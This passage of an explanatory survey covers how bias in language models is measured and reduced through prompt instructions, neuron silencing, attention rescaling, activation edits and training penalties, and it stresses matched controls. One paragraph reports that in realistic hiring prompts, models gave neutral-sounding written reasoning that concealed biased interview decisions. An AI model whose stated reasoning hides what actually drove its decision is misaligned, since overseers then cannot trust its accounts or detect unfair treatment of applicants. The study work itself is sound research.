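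| Addition to the prompt | Accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 9.65 |
| Random neutral sentence | 48.6% | 7.05 |
| Tailored neutral sentence | 50.4% | 6.91 |
| Suited instruction | 69.1% | 4.29 |
| Suited instruction and tailored sentence | 69.8% | 2.13 |

The random sentence serves as a matched control, much as random neurons do in experiments that alter a model's internals. The tailored sentence lowered the bias score by 2.74 points, but the random one lowered it by 2.60. On a second benchmark, the random sentence did better (2.82 against 3.41). Without this control, the tailoring would have received credit for nearly all of the reduction. Adding the tailored sentence to the instruction lowered bias by another 2.16 points, but the published comparison doesn't include the instruction with a random sentence, so the benefit of tailoring remains uncertain there too.

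Simple instructions worked less well on older models. In *Thinking Fair and Slow*, Furniturewala, Jandial and colleagues (2024) measured how often four models preferred a stereotyped sentence to one that went against the stereotype, with 50% as the ideal. An opening line saying that the text was unbiased made all four slightly worse. Mistral 7B's figure rose from 63.7% to 65.4%. It fell to about 58.5% when the researchers instead had the model spell out what its first answer implied and then write a new one.

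A team can also choose examples directly by their effect on fairness. Furniturewala and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Ma and colleagues that searches for prompts that produce fair predictions, but consider it impractical for general use because it needs too much computation. A simple version for translation would draw 16 random sets of examples, measure accuracy and the gender gaps on a development set, and keep the best set. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points across sets, the best of 16 should be about 5 points above the average, or somewhat less if the development set is small. This method needs 64 human translations and the attribution score needs only four, so the comparison should include what each method requires.

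### Checks after the repair

A prompt with WinoMT examples may teach the model WinoMT's sentence pattern, which always has two people and one pronoun. The team should remove from the test set every sentence that shares a template with an example. They should then repeat the test on text from another source, because an advantage that appears only on WinoMT would be of little use to people translating emails or news articles. Attanasio and colleagues suggest testing next on MuST-SHE and MT-GenEval, two collections of more natural sentences.

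The second check is a bias measure that was not used to choose the examples. None of the debiasing methods Wang and colleagues tried improved every measure. For gender, the fairness instruction lowered Qwen3-4B's average individual unfairness from 2.41 to 1.83 points but raised the disparity in false negatives from 3.71 to 5.24. In translation, a team that selects prompts by accuracy could check minimal pair accuracy and the spread of genders in sentences with "they".

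The team should test translation quality separately. Attanasio and colleagues used speeches from the European Parliament and automatic quality scores to choose their prompt that had no examples. Running the same test on the prompts with examples would show whether they make ordinary translations worse. The team should decide in advance how much loss of quality is acceptable.

It should also count empty, unusable and refused answers instead of dropping them. Gallegos and colleagues left out answers that did not pick one of the options. For questions about gender identity, the share left out rose from 0.3% to 5.1% with re-prompting, so the bias scores before and after re-prompting cover slightly different sets of questions.

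Results for single professions or groups are much less certain than the overall figure. With 50 test sentences about mechanics and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 6.5 points, and drawing more sets of examples doesn't reduce it. If the team checks 40 professions at the 5% level, about two will seem to have changed by chance. A real improvement for a small group may also go undetected. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, neither method reduced bias significantly for religion, which had only 600 questions. If accuracy for a profession falls in nearly every draw, the team should write new sentences about that profession and test the prompts on them before using any of the prompts.

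## Acting on neurons, attention and training through a score

A developer can also use scores to decide which part of the model to change. If a few neurons account for most of a model's preference for *el mecánico*, switching them off might remove the preference without any examples in the prompt. Link 4 then holds only if the change works better in the high-scoring parts than elsewhere.

The matched control makes the same change to an equal number of randomly chosen parts of the model. A team needs many random sets because results can vary widely between them, as Alam found with attention heads. If the team tries several strengths of the change on the chosen neurons and keeps the best, it has to do the same for the random ones.

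Switching off high-scoring neurons may disrupt the model more than switching off the same number of random ones. Attribution formulas often multiply by a neuron's activation, so high-scoring neurons tend to be very active. A disrupted model can look fairer because it predicts everything less confidently. The team should therefore pick random neurons that are about as active as the high-scoring ones, or compare the two changes at the same loss of general ability.

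### Silencing neurons

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, adapted integrated gradients to find neurons behind bias in BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word. They used prompts such as "The gender of this lonely person is", with the last word missing, and scored each neuron by its contribution to the difference between two groups' probabilities:

$$\mathrm{IG}^2(w_j) = w_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial\,\big|P(d_1 \mid \alpha w_j) - P(d_2 \mid \alpha w_j)\big|}{\partial w_j}\,d\alpha$$

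Here $w_j$ is the neuron's activation, and $P(d_1 \mid \alpha w_j)$ is the probability of the word for group $d_1$ when that activation is $\alpha$ times its normal value. The method zeroes every neuron whose score is at least a fifth of the highest score. In BERT, that meant about one neuron for gender, 15 for ethnicity and fewer than four for each of the other attributes.

Only one neuron changes in this formula, so its score is the gap between the groups with the neuron on minus the gap with it off. If the gap is 0.5 with the neuron on and 0.2 with it off, the score is 0.3. A high score therefore means, almost by definition, that silencing the neuron narrows the gap on these prompts. The researchers confirmed this on the same kind of prompt. For gender with negative adjectives, silencing the selected neurons narrowed the gap by 23% and doubling their activation widened it by 29%. Changing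 an equal number of other neurons had little effect.

StereoSet is a harder test because its sentences come from a different source. Each item has a stereotyped version, an opposite version and a meaningless one, such as girls being more "soft", more "determined" or more "fish" than boys. The stereotype score is the share of items in which the model rates the stereotype as more likely than its opposite, ideally 50%. The language modelling score is the share in which it rates a meaningful version as more likely than the meaningless one, ideally 100%. Silencing the neurons lowered the stereotype score from 56.9% to 52.8% in BERT and from 62.5% to 57.4% in RoBERTa, while the language modelling score fell by less than 1 point. The random-neuron comparison measured the probability gap and not the StereoSet scores, so these results support link 3 but leave link 4 open.

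Liu and colleagues also examined FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on rebalanced text. It had a lower stereotype score than RoBERTa (58.6%) but almost as many high-scoring neurons, 10.1 on average compared with 10.4. Of these neurons, 26.0% were in the two layers nearest the input, compared with 2.9% in RoBERTa. Someone who only counted high-scoring neurons would therefore have missed the improvement.

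### Fixing the inputs of the final layer

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* extends the approach to the newer models Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Mistral 7B. Its first step is to find words that provoke bias. GPT-4 suggested candidates, and the researchers inserted each one into templates that ask for a person's group. They averaged the model's probabilities for the groups over the templates and kept the words with the most lopsided predictions (the lowest entropy). For gender in Llama 3.1, the top adjectives were "gentle", "nurturing", "sensitive", "soft" and "sweet".

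The method then scores each input $h_j$ of the final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every word in its vocabulary. There are two versions, corresponding to the paper's two definitions of an unbiased model:

$$\text{Forward}(h_j) = \bar{h}_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial\,[1/H(p)]}{\partial h_j}\,d\alpha \qquad \text{Backward}(h_j) = \bar{h}_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_1, \dots, p_n)}{\partial h_j}\,d\alpha$$

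In both, $\bar{h}_j$ is the input's normal value, and $\alpha$ scales it from zero up to that value. The forward version starts from a word such as "gentle" and uses the inverse of the entropy $H$ to measure how certain the model is of the person's group. If setting an input to zero would turn an 80/20 split into an even one, its forward score is 1/0.72 – 1/1 = 0.39. The backward version starts from the groups and uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) to measure how much the predicted descriptions differ between them. The JSD is zero when the model describes all groups alike.

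Finally, the method ranks the inputs by average score and sets the top ones to a constant $C$. The table gives the stereotype scores on StereoSet as percentages.

| Model | Version | Gender | Nationality | Profession | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | original | 77.3 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 56.9 |
| | forward | 68.8 | 64.9 | 67.9 | 51.4 |
| | backward | 69.8 | 63.2 | 71.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | original | 82.4 | 66.3 | 70.9 | 57.9 |
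| | forward | 69.6 | 58.5 | 61.9 | 52.0 |
| | backward | 67.5 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 53.3 |
| Mistral | original | 72.4 | 60.0 | 69.4 | 60.8 |
| | forward | 68.3 | 55.1 | 65.8 | 55.4 |
| | backward | 68.3 | 54.2 | 59.1 | 54.9 |

Every score moved closer to 50%. Language modelling fell by less than 3 points in the Llama models, but the backward version lowered it by about 8 points in Mistral on both nationality and profession. Some of the improvements are based on few test items. The percentages for gender in Llama 3.1 imply 128 items, so the fall from 77.3% to 68.8% is a change in 11 of them.

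The change is also broader than silencing a handful of neurons. The researchers tried holding 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the inputs at –2, –1, 0, 1 or 2, for a total of 20 combinations for each attribute. The published results for Llama 3.1 match entries in the tables of this search, so the researchers seem to have chosen the settings on the same items they reported results for, even though the paper describes separate validation and test halves.

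The search also shows that the results depended heavily on the constant. The forward score helped to choose which inputs to change but did not show what value to give them. It describes what happens when an input is set to zero, but the best constants for Llama 3.1 were 2 for gender, 1 for nationality, –1 for profession and –2 for religion. With a constant of zero, the stereotype score for nationality stayed between 68.0% and 69.4%, about where it started, and the stereotype score for religion rose in three of the four settings.

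To test the choice of inputs, the researchers fixed random inputs at the same settings, with 50 random draws for each attribute. In Llama 3.1, the forward method had better stereotype and language modelling scores than random choice for every attribute except profession, where it reduced bias but made language modelling slightly worse. The researchers had chosen the settings for the high-scoring inputs, so random inputs might have come closer with their own best settings.

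The advantage is clearer on WinoBias, where the model chooses a pronoun in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because [blank] did not like the design". The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the stereotyped pronoun and the other one.

| Model | Original | Random inputs fixed | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 25.3 | 19.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 91.4 | 56.6 | 3.0 |
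| Mistral | 22.5 | 23.8 | 12.4 |

This is some of the best evidence for link 4, because the differences from the control are large in all three models. The control also limits how much can be claimed, because fixing random inputs removed more than a third of Llama 3.2's gap. The model then chose neither pronoun 5% of the time, which it had never done before. Choosing the provoking words by entropy contributed less. Without that step, the backward version did equally well on Llama 3.1, and the forward version did slightly better on Llama 3.2.

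On BBQ, the benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions, simply instructing the model to be fair worked about as well as changing its internals. Averaged over both kinds of question, Llama 3.1's accuracy was 80.6% with the instruction, 77.7% with the forward method and 81.7% with the backward method. Llama 3.2 did best with the instruction, at 75.9%, compared with 75.2% for the forward method and 74.0% for the backward method. But the instruction reduced accuracy on answerable questions more than the internal changes did, so those changes may suit tasks where the text usually gives the answer.

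A gap can also shrink partly because results get worse for one group. When Llama 3.1 predicted occupations from biographies, the backward method cut the gender gap in correct predictions from 6.1 points to 1.4. Accuracy for men rose from 69.2% to 71.6%, but accuracy for women fell from 76.4% to 70.6%.

### Turning down attention

*Attention Speaks Volumes* (Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran, 2025) studies questions with two candidate answers and no basis for choosing between them. In one example, a grandson and a grandfather are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. The bias ratio $b$ is the model's probability for the more probable answer divided by its probability for the other. If the model gives "grandfather" 60% and "grandson" 40%, $b$ is 1.5.

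Their method, ATLAS, works on one prompt at a time:

1. For each layer, average over all heads the attention from the last token of the prompt to the preferred candidate, here "grandfather".
2. Take the layer with the highest average and multiply that attention by a factor between 0.01 and 1, choosing the factor that brings $b$ closest to 1.
3. Repeat with the next two layers.

The researchers summarise the results with a score that equals 1 when the model has no preference on any of $N$ prompts:

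$$\mathrm{EBS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,1-b_i}$$

A ratio of 1.5 contributes 0.61 and a ratio of 3 contributes 0.14. On questions about age, ATLAS raised the score from 0.31 to 0.75 in GPT-J, a 2021 model, and from 0.40 to 0.51 in Llama 3. The average gain over all datasets was 0.31 for GPT-J and 0.13 for Llama 3. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 0.34% on average.

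As a control, the researchers rescaled attention in three random layers of GPT-J, in three from the middle of the ranking and in the three lowest. Rescaling the top three layers reduced bias the most in every category, which supports link 4 for this model. Whether the score locates bias is less clear. The researchers also tried ranking layers by the difference in attention between the two candidates, which seems a more direct sign of unequal treatment, but this worked less well in all 11 categories (0.61 against 0.75 for age). The more successful ranking may just find the layers where the model selects its answer, and it might pick the same layers when the answer is correct and well supported.

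ATLAS is therefore suitable only for questions already known to be unanswerable. If the text said that the grandson had struggled with the app, bringing the two probabilities closer together would make the answer worse. The method also needs the two candidate answers in advance and may test up to 33 settings for each prompt. Even when it succeeds, the user sees only one answer. When GPT-J always gave its most probable answer, ATLAS switched that answer in 26% to 83% of prompts, depending on the category, so many users would see the opposite choice rather than a neutral one.

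### Neutralising a direction in a hiring model

Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that changing a model's internals can reduce bias when prompts fail to. They asked models whether to interview job applicants whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender. In simple versions of this test, an instruction not to discriminate usually removes the bias. The researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

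Bias then came back even though every prompt contained an anti-bias instruction. Interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications, so reading it would not have revealed the bias.

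For open models from the Gemma and Mistral families, the researchers then changed the activations. In each layer, they computed the average activations $r_+$ and $r_-$ for texts about two groups, such as white and Black people. They divided the difference by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each component and scaled the result to length 1, which gives a direction $u$. The score of an activation $v$ is its projection on that direction, $\langle v, u \rangle$, and the edit moves this score to the midpoint between the groups:

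$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\langle r_+, u\rangle + \langle r_-, u\rangle\big), \qquad v' = v + \big(m - \langle v, u\rangle\big)\,u$$

If the average scores for the two groups are 3 and 1, the midpoint is 2. Activations with scores of 2.7 and 1.2 would both move to a score of 2, while the parts of each activation at right angles to the direction would stay the same. Setting the score to zero was worse because, in early trials, it left some models, such as Gemma-3, unable to give valid answers.

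The edit usually reduced the difference in interview rates to less than 1%, and always to less than 2.5%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models. The edit also reduced bias when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network, a clue that deleting names from résumés would not have removed. The networks were those of Morehouse College and Howard University, which are both historically Black, and of Emory and Georgetown.

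This is strong evidence for link 3, because Karvonen and Marks took the directions from short artificial scenarios and tested them on real résumés. Such transfer is not guaranteed. They cite a 2025 study in which Nguyen and Tan halved racial bias in two smaller models, but the edit worked poorly with other prompt templates.

A random direction would be too easy a control for link 4. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most directions carry little information, so editing one would probably change almost nothing. A better control is a direction that separates résumés by something real but irrelevant, such as the applicant's hobby. If neutralising that direction also reduced the racial gap, the debiasing edit would be working by disturbing the model in general.

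### Penalising the score during training

Wang and colleagues changed the model permanently instead. While training it to recognise hate speech, they minimised

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ measures the model's errors and $L_{\text{debias}}$ is the average attribution score on the identity words in a comment. A larger $\alpha$ puts more pressure on the model to lower those scores. The researchers tried strengths from 0.01 to 100 for most attribution methods, and chose between them by the harmonic mean of accuracy and 100 minus the measured unfairness. A model with 78% accuracy and a false-negative disparity of 10 points gets 83.6. Cutting the disparity to 5 points at the cost of one point of accuracy raises that to 85.1, so the procedure would accept the trade.

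The disparity in false negatives fell substantially for race, gender and religion. Other improvements depended on the type of bias, with individual unfairness falling for race, the accuracy disparity for gender, and all three group disparities for religion. The paper reports no comparable general improvement in false-positive disparity for race or gender.

The researchers chose the penalty strength separately for each fairness measure, so the model with the lowest false-negative disparity may not be the one with the lowest individual unfairness. A platform that deploys a single model may therefore not get both improvements. An earlier study had found that such penalties can make models less fair. Wang and colleagues attribute the different result to that study tuning the strength for accuracy alone.

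Attention and the length of the input × gradient vector gave the best balance of fairness and accuracy. Combining a penalty with an established debiasing method worked better than either alone.

Two comparisons would show what the score contributes. In the first, the team penalises the scores on ordinary words such as "street", to test whether the benefit comes from making the model less sensitive to single words in general. In the second, the team penalises the swap effect itself, by training the model to give the same probability when the group mentioned in a comment is replaced with another. If that works equally well, the team doesn't need to compute attributions.

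### Why the highest score may not mark the best place to intervene

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared where a causal method locates a fact in a model with where an edit changes that fact best. Adiga and colleagues cite the paper as a reason to validate such methods carefully. It found that a fact's location was a poor guide to where to edit. One possible reason is that later layers restore what an edit removes, and another is that the same information also travels by another route. The same may have happened with bias when Alam switched off attention heads without making the answers fairer.

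*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* allows a similar comparison between layers. Scores were typically hundreds or thousands of times larger in the last layer than in the first, and changing the last layer worked at least as well in 14 of 16 comparisons. Both exceptions were in Llama 3.2. In one of them, nationality, the backward scores were about 90 times smaller in the first layer, but changing that layer lowered the stereotype score to 57.4%, compared with 62.9% for the last layer. The size of the score was therefore a reasonable but not reliable guide to which layer to change.

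Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, ran a random control and measured the damage to the model as well. They studied whether models continue "We are so" more positively than "They are so" when the prompt assigns them one of 165 identities, such as liberals or nurses. They scored edges, which are the connections that carry information from one unit of the network to a later one:

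$$\text{score} = \left|\,\nabla_{a_{\text{dst}}} L \cdot \left(a_{\text{src}}^{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{src}}^{\text{corr}}\right)\right|$$

The difference in brackets is how much the sending unit's activation changes when a meaningless word replaces the identity in the prompt. The gradient estimates how strongly the receiving unit affects the bias measure $L$. The researchers then fed the altered activations through the 1% of edges with the highest scores, and separately through the same number of random edges. The table shows the changes in bias and in performance on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible continuations.

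| Model | Bias, top edges | Bias, random edges | HellaSwag, top edges | HellaSwag, random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | –3.2% | –1.6% | –7.0% | –5.5% |
| GPT-2 Large | –14.8% | –5.7% | –23.7% | –29.0% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | –26.4% | –6.3% | –64.2% | –65.6% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | –35.6% | –9.9% | –54.0% | –50.4% |

The top edges reduced bias two to four times as much as random ones for a similar loss of ability, so the score does identify edges that matter to this bias. The intervention is still useless as a repair, because it reduced bias by 36% but left Llama 3 barely able to predict text. The model's perplexity rose by about 101,000, while guessing uniformly among its 128,256 tokens would give a perplexity of 128,256.

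Prama and colleagues conclude that the pathways behind the bias are entangled with general language ability. By their own criterion, replacing the signal on those pathways should then do more damage than replacing it on random edges. But replacing it on random edges did about as much harm on HellaSwag and raised perplexity more in all 12 comparisons. A simpler explanation is that replacing the signal on any 1% of a model's edges breaks the model. A gentler change might separate the bias from the ability, as the hiring study largely did.

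The claim that the bias is localised also depends on what the researchers measured. In GPT-2 Small, removing the top 5% of edges eliminated at least 90% of the attribution score. But when they replaced the signal on the top 5% of edges and measured the bias itself, it fell by only 5.7%.

The evidence for instability is stronger. The researchers compared the 300 highest-scoring edges before and after training the models further on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the identities in the prompts. For positive statements about "we", GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its top edges, Llama 3 about half and Llama 2 2%. Training designed to reduce the bias replaced all of Llama 3's top edges for those statements. A developer who repairs a model by changing selected edges would therefore have to find them again after every update.

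### What a bias probe detects

Researchers often look for bias with a linear probe, which predicts a person's group from a weighted sum of a model's activations. The probe can succeed even on a fair model. For example, a model translating a sentence about a mechanic into Spanish has to represent whether the mechanic is "she" or "he" to choose between *la* and *el*, so a probe's success at predicting the mechanic's gender isn't evidence of bias.

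Hai and Li (2026) show in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* that the result also depends heavily on the test sentences. They used six open models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B, and measured each probe by its AUC, the chance that it correctly ranks a random pair of sentences, one from each group. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When every sentence named a group, as in "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the AUC was close to 1. On more realistic mixtures, it was about 0.55 to 0.75.

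They derive the best AUC that any probe can reach when a share $\alpha$ of the sentences name a group:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\max} = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

Here $s$ is the distance between the two groups' activations in standard deviations, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The three terms cover pairs in which both sentences name a group, one does, or neither does. In the last case the probe can only guess. The measured distances were all above 8, so both values of $\Phi$ are practically 1. The maximum is therefore 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755 if 30% of the sentences name a group, and 0.595 if 10% do.

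The model is the same in both tests. The AUC drops from 1 to 0.755 because Hai and Li gave the neutral sentences random labels, so there was no group for the probe to find in them. A low AUC may also be due to a small sample. According to their formulas, an audit with 100 test sentences has an 80% chance of detecting well-separated groups only if about 16% of the sentences name a group. With 1,000 sentences, about 5% is enough. An auditor whose test sentences fall short of these percentages should report that the test was too weak, not that the model is unbiased.

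Even a well-powered probe can't show whether the model used the information the probe detected. In the hiring study, the résumés carried signs of race and gender in both the simple and the realistic tests, so a probe would probably have detected the applicant's group in both. But with anti-bias instructions, the decisions depended on the group only when the prompt included realistic details. In the settings that were already unbiased, neutralising the race and gender directions changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8%. To learn whether a model uses the group, a researcher has to change the name on the résumé, or the activations that represent the group, and see whether the decision changes.
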